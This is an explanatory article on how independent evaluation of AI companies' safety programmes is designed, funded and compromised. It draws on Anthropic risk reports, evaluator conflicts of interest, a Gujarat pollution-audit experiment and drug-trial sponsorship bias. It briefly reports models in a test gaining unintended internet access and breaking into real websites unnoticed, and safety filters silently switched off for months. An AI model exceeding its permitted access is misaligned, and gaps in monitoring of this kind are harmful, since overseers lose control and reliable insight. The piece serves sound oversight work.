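# Independent evaluation of AI safety programmes run or funded by AI companies

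## What is evaluated, who evaluates it, and what independence means

In an independent evaluation of an AI safety programme, outsiders judge the work that an AI company does, or pays others to do, to reduce the risks of AI systems. A safety programme can be a research team, a system that monitors models in use, a written report on risk or a set of grants. Some companies run such programmes on their own models, and some also give money to funds that support safety research elsewhere. In both cases, independence is difficult because the company may choose the evaluator, pay for the evaluation, hold the data and influence what the evaluator publishes.

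Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as through sabotage or help with biological weapons. It then covers the evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and Anthropic's judgement of the remaining risk. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risk and write the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve it and decide how development and release should proceed. The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and the next in August.

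The Alignment Project gives grants to outside researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute launched the project in July 2025 and put its total support at £27 million when announcing the first 60 grants. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic contribute, alongside governments and philanthropic funders. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said the company joined because the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions.

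### Three questions

An evaluator of either programme could ask whether the model is safe, whether a particular safety measure works, or whether the programme made a difference. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

An episode from Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how the answers can differ. Anthropic fits its models with classifiers, automated filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A software flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody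 could find the problem later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic eventually ran one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human message from the period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 of them came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate exercises in breaking the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

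Anthropic wrote in the same report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors, so nobody could call them harmless with the filter off. The filter may have worked well wherever it ran. A tester who attacked the public product would have found it working and never learnt of the gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the general point that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is whether a company's monitors cover all deployments.

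It is harder to judge whether the programme made a difference, because that depends on what would have happened without it. The eleven months with the filter off are only weak evidence. No clear misuse turned up, but the people on the feedback platforms were mostly hired contractors in short conversations, which tells little about what the public would do with an unfiltered model. The reporting programme's record in this episode is mixed, since it first gave too much reassurance and later made the error public. Anthropic now says that its February report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it has corrected its rating for that month from "very low" to "low". An evaluator would still have to establish whether Anthropic found the gap because it had to write these reports, or whether its engineers would have found it anyway.

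That last inquiry is programme evaluation, which judges whether a programme did what it set out to do and what difference it made. AI companies commission little of it. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own procedures and expressly excludes "substantive outcomes". The company grades itself on its safety goals. In April 2026, it counted two goals as achieved, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). These were to launch a group of ambitious research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention. Both goals were activities, and a programme evaluator would want to know whether completing them reduced risk.

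### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify evaluations by the evaluator's relationship to the work. In a first-party evaluation, an organisation judges its own work. In a second-party evaluation, the evaluator has a stake in the work as a customer or funder, as when a manufacturer inspects its supplier. In a third-party evaluation, the evaluator is neither the producer nor the user.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a first-party assessment published with two reviews. Two other Anthropic employees wrote one review, so it is also first-party. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the other, which counts as third-party. For grants, the category depends on what the evaluator is judging. The UK AI Security Institute acts as a second party when it checks whether a researcher delivered the promised work. If the Institute or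 a company that contributes to the fund evaluates the fund as a whole, it is judging its own decisions.

A third-party evaluator is not necessarily independent of the company it evaluates. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* pointed out that Accenture already had a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to large firms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people.

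### The five parts of independence

Independence is easier to judge as five separate questions: who chooses the evaluator and the individuals who do the work; who pays, and on what conditions; who chooses the questions and methods; who controls access to models, documents and staff; and who decides what to publish. An evaluator can be independent in any one of these respects but not the others.

The terms in Anthropic's policy for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports illustrate this, as do the extracts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

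| Part | Anthropic, for reviewers of Risk Reports | OpenAI, for outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Anthropic selects; its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve | OpenAI invites the testers |
| Funding | Reviewers may hold no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on AI companies | OpenAI offers pay or free use of models, never contingent on results; some testers decline |
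| Questions and methods | Anthropic lists the topics, including its reasoning and its redactions | Testers apply their own methods or comment on OpenAI's |
| Access | The whole report, apart from redactions for legal reasons | Early versions of models, some without safeguards |
| Publication | Reviewers may publish criticism but no confidential information | OpenAI reviews and approves the text for confidentiality and accuracy |

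Neither arrangement is clearly more independent. OpenAI's testers can try out a model themselves but need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's reviewers have more freedom in what they publish, but they review an argument that Anthropic wrote. Anthropic's arrangement is also largely a promise. The company must obtain a full outside review only when a report covers a model past a high threshold for automating AI research and also omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Otherwise, it is up to the Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's management, to ask for one. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

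In practice, an evaluator may be independent in some respects but not others. METR told NPR's readers, through a disclosure in one of its reports, that it takes no payment from AI companies and controls its own methods, yet it depends on those companies for access to unreleased models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the model Astra before release but received four, so it cut the scope of its assessment. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 business days or more are often necessary. When OpenAI brought in four outside organisations in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases the company could approve each member of the team and choose which employees they spoke to. OpenAI replied, in Boise State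 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, defines a "meaningfully independent" evaluator as one that keeps full editorial control, is not owned or governed by a frontier AI company, has no other significant business with one, and accepts no reward that depends on its findings. Accenture's other work for Anthropic would count against it under this definition. The definition is weaker on appointment, because it lets the companies choose among the evaluators who qualify.

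### Conflicts of interest and bias

A conflict of interest is a tie of money, career or loyalty that gives an evaluator a reason to reach or avoid a particular finding. Financial conflicts include fees, shares, other contracts and a pending job offer. Non-financial conflicts include friendship, family ties, loyalty to a former employer, shared convictions, and the hope that the company will invite the evaluator back.

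Non-financial conflicts of interest are common in AI evaluation and harder to write rules for than financial ones. METR disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also disclosed that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with company employees. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a relative, partner or housemate at Anthropic, but its minimum list doesn't include friends or past jobs there.

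In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that the organisations behind the open letter share board members, have people who have worked at AI companies, and receive money from a small circle of philanthropists with industry ties. His sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticises AEF-1, the Forum's standard for evaluators and the source of the 20-day figure. He argues that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard has no remedy for an evaluator who softens a finding to keep future access. He calls the resulting evaluations captured.

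The ties he lists show that an evaluator has a conflict of interest, but not that its findings are biased. Despite the ties it disclosed, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One unfavourable verdict doesn't show that METR is always unbiased, because bias can also show in what an evaluator never tests. To judge bias, a reader has to look at the work as well as the ties. Stricter rules could not remove every tie either. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies.

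### Why the company takes part, and why it should not be the only judge

The case for involving the company is that it has the expertise and the evidence. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them itself to learn how dangerous they could become if someone else retrained them for harm. The work needed equipment and skills that are scarce outside the large laboratories, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results, then recorded which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the rest. OpenAI has an interest in saying that such work depends on OpenAI, but the constraint is real. It also applied to the missing classifiers, where outsiders had no transcripts to search.

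One reason not to leave the judgement to the company is that it sets the standard its models are judged against. Anthropic writes the thresholds that its models must not cross without stronger safeguards. Until May 2026, the threshold for novel biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August Anthropic reported that its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The company said the new threshold better fits the threat it has in mind. That may be right, but readers who have only the company's word cannot tell whether the change was justified or just convenient.

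Companies also miss their own failures. thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing a good deal it could have kept quiet, but doubts its assurance that it would notice models misbehaving. He points out that in one of Anthropic's own tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites three times, and that Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Outsiders without access can do little more than ask the company questions. The US congressman Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, a security-testing firm, had seen anomalous activity before 23 July, and wrote in a follow-up letter that the company's response had not addressed the question.

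Internal criticism helps only as far as the company acts on it. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and printed them, but published the report anyway.

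### What outside assessment can add

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, presents the companies' own view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which identifies three uses for outside assessors.

Confirmation means checking the developer's work within the developer's own framework. An assessor might rerun a test whose result fell just short of a danger threshold, ask whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology, or trace the argument from test results to the decision to release. In a robustness assessment, outsiders use methods they choose themselves, including attacks on the safeguards, to see whether the developer's conclusion still holds. Supplementation means providing expertise the company lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test that the company could not design itself.

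The Forum acknowledges that reviewing documents shows how a safeguard should work but may miss how it works in practice, and that even expert attackers may overlook a method that others discover after release. Its account of independence is less thorough. It allows internal staff to carry out robustness assessments if they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests. It would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and it leaves the timing and depth of the work to the developer. It sees outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. All three uses concern models and safeguards, so the Forum's scheme does not cover whether a safety programme made any difference.

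A company can influence an outside evaluation at each stage. Someone appoints and pays the evaluator, the company grants access, the evaluator tests the models or examines the company's argument, and the two sides then agree on what the public may read. An early restriction limits the later stages, since evaluators cannot test what they cannot see. Grants raise a further problem because the company's money pays for the safety work itself, so its influence can begin with the choice of what to study.

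## How payment and selection change what evaluators report

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can end up writing a favourable report in several ways, most of which don't involve lying. Most obviously, the evaluator has a reason to soften a harsh report if it is likely to lose them the next contract, and a reputation for leniency may also bring in other clients.

An evaluator who softens a finding they believe to be right is being dishonest, but a company's choice of evaluators can have the same effect even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators report exactly what they believe, but some need more evidence than others before they call a system dangerous. If the company keeps rehiring the ones whose reports it likes, it will end up with lenient reports.

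Funding can also bias the research itself. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways this happens in drug research, including through the framing of the question, the design of the study, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. The same biases could arise in AI safety. If a company asks whether its model refuses a list of known harmful requests, the answer may be true but leave out how the model behaves when it works alone for hours. A new safety filter also looks better when compared with no filter than with the best one available. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reports of randomised trials, recommends that researchers state the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Readers need this information to judge whether the comparison was relevant.

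Evaluators often have to interpret ambiguous evidence. If a model behaves suspiciously in three runs out of 200, one person sees noise and another sees a warning. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests, so an evaluator in that position may be biased yet entirely sincere.

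A company can leave a report unpublished. If it commissions ten evaluations and releases only the seven favourable ones, those seven may each be accurate but misleading as a set. Checking the evaluators' honesty would not reveal the problem, because they may have done nothing wrong.

### A model of the evaluator's choice

A short calculation shows when an evaluator has a financial reason to lie. Suppose the evaluator has found something bad and must decide whether to report it. Let V be the value of having the contract renewed, and d the drop in the chance of renewal after a bad report. Telling the truth then costs dV on average. Let q be the chance that somebody catches a false report, and L what the evaluator loses in that case, through a fine, a lost licence or a ruined reputation. Lying then costs qL on average. The evaluator gains by reporting truthfully only if

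qL ≥ dV

Suppose, using invented figures, that renewal is worth $2 million and a bad report cuts the chance of it by half. A truthful bad report then costs the evaluator $1 million in expected business. If there is a 5% chance (q) that someone catches a false report, the evaluator's loss from being caught (L) must reach $20 million before honesty pays. Few small evaluators have that much to lose, so the threat would probably not work on them even if somebody were willing to make it. If more checking raised q to 20%, L would need to be only $5 million.

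If d instead falls to zero because the company has no say in who gets the next contract, the right-hand side becomes zero. The evaluator then has no renewal to protect, so even a small penalty is enough. In this model, taking the choice of evaluator away from the company has a larger effect than quadrupling the rate of checks.

In practice, d is hard to reduce to zero, since other potential clients may also read the report. Even if d were zero, an evaluator could save money by making up results instead of running real tests. If c is the amount saved, the condition becomes qL ≥ dV + c, so someone still has to check the evaluator's work.

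The calculation applies only to an evaluator who knows that the finding is bad. It does not address a badly chosen question or a sincere but generous reading of the evidence.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a change in these incentives on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's water and air.

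As safeguards, the regulator recertified every audit team every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

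The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. It randomly assigned 233 of them to a new four-part set of rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old rules.

| Part | What changed | Term in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew the auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept | Lowers d |
| Central payment | Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work | Lowers d and removes the need to cut costs |
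| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings at the same spots, unannounced, usually within two weeks or so | Raises q |
| Pay for accuracy, second year only | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000 | Puts a price on inaccuracy |

To find out what auditors did under the old rules, the researchers also had the colleges back-check a sample of those plants near the end of the second year. The researchers did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator.

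Auditors under the old system often reported false readings. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with fewer than one in five back-checks. The auditors were probably choosing numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

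Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some false reporting continued, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings still falling in that narrow band, compared with 14% of back-checks.

The most telling comparison is within the audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants under the new rules. The same firms reported different results depending on who had hired them and who was checking their work, which rules out the idea that the reform merely attracted more honest auditors.

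Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The drop came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to how the regulator punished violations. Once the audits became believable, the worst polluters faced the greatest risk of severe penalties, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

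The pollution result is less certain than the result on reporting. It depends heavily on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules, and the estimate falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They argue that the high readings were genuine because the same plants had a record of violations. They also tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

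### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts of the new rules mattered, because the plants under those rules got all four. A difference between the groups shows that the combination works, but some parts may have done nothing. To separate the four parts completely, the researchers would have needed up to 16 groups, one for each combination, with only about 30 plants in each. They judged the sample too small even to test the parts one by one.

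The parts of the reform may also have depended on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients, even with back-checks. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old fee, they could not have afforded to take the samples. Copying only one part might therefore bring much less than a quarter of the benefit, or none.

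There is also some weaker evidence. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the bonus for accuracy was introduced. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, presumably because they now thought those plants could be checked too.

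Italy provides evidence on changing how auditors are assigned with fewer other changes at the same time. In 2011 it stopped letting mayors appoint their own municipalities' auditors and began assigning auditors at random. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses the reform's staggered start to compare municipalities before and after the change. Municipalities with randomly assigned auditors ran better surpluses and repaid more debt, and the gains were larger where the risk of a captured auditor had been greatest under the old system. This supports the view that the power to appoint matters by itself. However, Vannutelli measured municipal finances rather than the accuracy of audit reports, and the reform wasn't a randomised experiment across municipalities. She also found larger gains where auditors had more expertise, and raises the possibility of a trade-off between auditors'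 impartiality and their expertise.

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines require random assignment and a second check of the auditors' work. The experimenters belong to J-PAL, a research network, so it has an interest in the reform's success. J-PAL's later account, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, adds that software now selects the auditors, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and that plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. The fixed fee is relevant to AI because, in the model, the company's money does harm through d, and d can be low even when the company pays, provided that it controls neither the choice of evaluator nor the amount. It is unclear whether the gains last. Duflo and colleagues measured only two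 years and warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Sponsorship and results in medicine

The Gujarat auditors mostly misreported a number. Medical researchers have spent decades studying less visible ways that payment can affect findings, by comparing trials that a manufacturer paid for with trials that it didn't. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a systematic review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, covered 75 papers that made this comparison. Together, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

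Sponsored studies were more likely than other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. For favourable overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

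Technical quality did not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they allocated patients to treatments or kept track of them, and sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often (ratio 0.83), which is consistent with a generous reading of the evidence. An assessor using a standard checklist of good methods would have missed most of the problem.

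Sponsorship may not have caused the gap. Companies know their own products and may pay for trials of the promising ones, in which case sponsored trials would have better results even if everyone ran them impartially. The Cochrane comparison can't rule this out, because the two groups of studies often tested different drugs.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed the objection by comparing trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. In one of her examples, reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its manufacturer, Wyeth, funded, and in one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are few, but her analysis began with 509 published trials. On average, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial,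 Drug Discovery News reports.

A more promising drug cannot explain that difference, since Effexor is the same molecule whoever pays for the trial. The differences Oostrom could observe between the trials did not explain it either. Publication bias, the tendency for trials with unwelcome results to go unpublished, explained an important part of it. Devji and Busse (2017), in their commentary on the Cochrane review, note that agreements letting sponsors limit academic authors' independence are common. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, where researchers publicly record a trial before they run it, may remove the bias, because others can then see when a result is missing.

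Cochrane's search ended in 2015, and later studies of the same question have had more mixed results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports results in the sponsor's favour in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded by industry and others. But highly cited trials are an unusual group, and the comparison includes no trials without industry funding. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, found no link between industry involvement and the size of the reported effect (the ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no difference). Industry had funded 88% of those trials, and the researchers concede that the remaining 12% may have been too few to reveal a link. Oostrom's comparison is the hardest of these results to explain away, although it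 covers only psychiatric drugs.

### What carries over to AI safety

Evaluators can feel pressure to please a company even when it pays them no fee. For METR, the incentive is access to unreleased models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators may avoid findings that would put future access at risk. They also see a significant risk of rubber-stamping where evaluators compete for contracts from the companies they judge. They list other sources of funding, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work.

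The pressure may be even stronger in AI, because an evaluator of the most advanced models has only a handful of possible clients, while an auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant could look for another among hundreds. Each client is therefore more valuable to the evaluator, and all of them are likely to read a critical report.

As in medicine, funding can also skew AI evaluations without anyone being dishonest. Evaluators usually have a few weeks with a model and sometimes only days. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do, so a tester with little time can truthfully report finding nothing alarming. A partial remedy used in medicine is to write down the tests, the comparison and the pass mark before seeing any results, and to publish that plan along with the funder's part in it. The ratio of 1.27 comes from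 studies of drugs and devices, so it would be a mistake to discount a company-funded AI evaluation by that amount.

The back-check is much harder to copy in AI safety. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the reading with a legal limit. No such measurement exists for most of the large questions about AI safety. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators using different threat models and scoring rules, and tests whose results can change substantially with small differences in the set-up or model version. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, that does not prove that either reported falsely.

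In the model, q is therefore very small for the judgements that matter most. With q at 1% and the other figures as before, L would have to be $100 million, which is not a realistic penalty for a nonprofit with a few dozen staff. The case for keeping the company out of decisions to appoint or renew evaluators is stronger in AI than it was in Gujarat, because a false report is less likely to be caught afterwards.

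A second team can check some parts of an AI evaluation. It can rerun a recorded test on the same checkpoint, rescore a random fifth of the transcripts, or establish plain facts about safeguards. For example, someone with access to the system's settings could have determined whether Anthropic's classifiers were running on its contractors' traffic. No second reading could settle whether the remaining risk was "low" or "very low", because that was a judgement. An evaluation that separates factual claims from judgements at least allows others to check the factual claims.

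Paying for accuracy looks like a poor fit for evaluations of AI safety programmes. Auditors in Gujarat could be rewarded for matching the back-check because the back-check was treated as the truth. But if AI evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator, each would do best by guessing what the other would write, and an evaluator who found something the other had missed would lose the bonus.

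It is tempting to make back-checks cheap by having an AI system do them. They are only useful if the checker makes different mistakes from the thing it checks. The engineering colleges in Gujarat met this condition fairly well, since they were certified for another class of plant and never audited the plants in the sample. An AI auditor built on the same underlying model as the system it examines may not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats the problem as one of correlated errors. Let the examined system miss a fault with probability p_A and the auditor with probability p_B, and let ρ be the correlation between the two misses. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that both miss it is

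p_A p_B + ρ √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

If two checks each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults escape both. That share rises to 5.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, so the second check still helps, but far less than its own error rate would suggest.

Random assignment also needs adapting. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all qualified for the same standard task. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably a few hundred people specialise in evaluating frontier AI, and their organisations focus on different subjects, such as deception or biology. A lottery among all of them would often pick a team with the wrong expertise, and the Italian finding about expertise suggests that this would make evaluations worse. Duflo and colleagues propose longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which seems right for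 AI companies. A body outside the company could also choose from a short list of qualified evaluators, which would remove most of the company's influence without a lottery.

Gujarat also had the power to penalise plants, which no reform of the evaluators can supply. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and a truthful report could bring similar penalties. Brundage and colleagues describe AI evaluation as voluntary, apart from some commitments under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and say that companies hold most of the leverage over its terms. A company can usually decline to take part if it dislikes the evaluator assigned to it.

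## Who chooses and pays the evaluators of AI companies

AI companies can veto the choice of outside evaluator under almost every current arrangement. Funding varies more. Accenture charges the company it evaluates, several nonprofits rely on donations and accept only free access and computing power from companies, and governments fund their own institutes.

| Evaluator | Who appoints | Who pays | Other ties |
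|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, directly | A joint business group that helps large firms adopt Claude; a similar partnership with OpenAI |
| METR, at OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Each company decides whether to give access | Donors; companies supply access and free model use | A building shared with some company staff; personal relationships |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | Donors; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | 38% of 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI |
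| UK AI Security Institute | Each company decides whether to give access | The British government | AI companies contribute to a grant fund that the Institute runs |

Companies often use several kinds of evaluator at once. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with private testers including METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

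### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring evaluators inside the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture as the first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to expose flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity in the field, so this figure is not the price of evaluating Claude.

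Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI in practice will inform the evaluations. It also concedes that nobody has settled how to fund such work. In the long term, Anthropic wants the money to come from governments or a common pool, as it proposed in June (The Tribune, *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). For now, it pays Accenture directly, citing the "importance and urgency of this work" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, stresses that it is awkward for a company to pay its evaluator while saying that someone else should. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators.

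Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps large firms move from AI trials to using AI throughout their operations (Anthropic, 2025). About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, the report could damage a business that Faculty's colleagues at Accenture are building. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict, and Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment.

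Accenture would face much the same difficulty evaluating OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. Having ties to both companies doesn't remove the difficulty, because Accenture gains when large firms trust either company's products.

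In the earlier model of an evaluator's choice, truthful reporting pays only if the expected penalty for a false report (qL) is at least as large as the expected loss of renewal business (dV). This case needs another term. Let W be the value of the evaluator's other business with the company, and e the drop in the chance of keeping it after a bad report. The condition becomes

qL ≥ dV + eW

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the evaluation contract is worth $2 million and a bad report halves the chance of renewal. The evaluator's other business with the company is worth $100 million, and a bad report lowers the chance of keeping it by five percentage points. The evaluator's expected loss from a bad report is then $1 million in evaluation work and $5 million in other business. Anthropic's own long-term remedy, a pooled fund that both chose and paid the evaluator, would remove only the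 $1 million loss. The conflict would remain unless Accenture also gave up the business group.

There is still a reasonable case for Accenture. It has many other clients, so it could survive without Anthropic and has a great deal to lose from a scandal (its L is high). It also doesn't depend on the small circle of philanthropic funders that Bak-Coleman criticised. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. A large consultancy can probably hire faster than any of them.

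A large firm's reputation is not a dependable safeguard. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

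### The evaluators' open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, dated the same day as the Accenture announcement, would apply a similar rule to AI by barring evaluators from other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture's fee alone would be acceptable, since the letter rules out a fee only if it depends on the findings.

The letter also asks each company to admit several evaluation groups and to give all of them the access its own safety staff have. The Straits Times reported more than 100 signatories on the first day, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported more than 200 by October, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel.

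The letter's sponsors have an interest in its terms. Transluce's *Governance* page states that the nonprofit, which evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce hopes to place more of its evaluators inside AI companies, and a rule that shut out large consultancies would leave more of that work to nonprofits like Transluce. The Enron case supports the rule regardless of who proposes it.

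### Evaluators who take no fee

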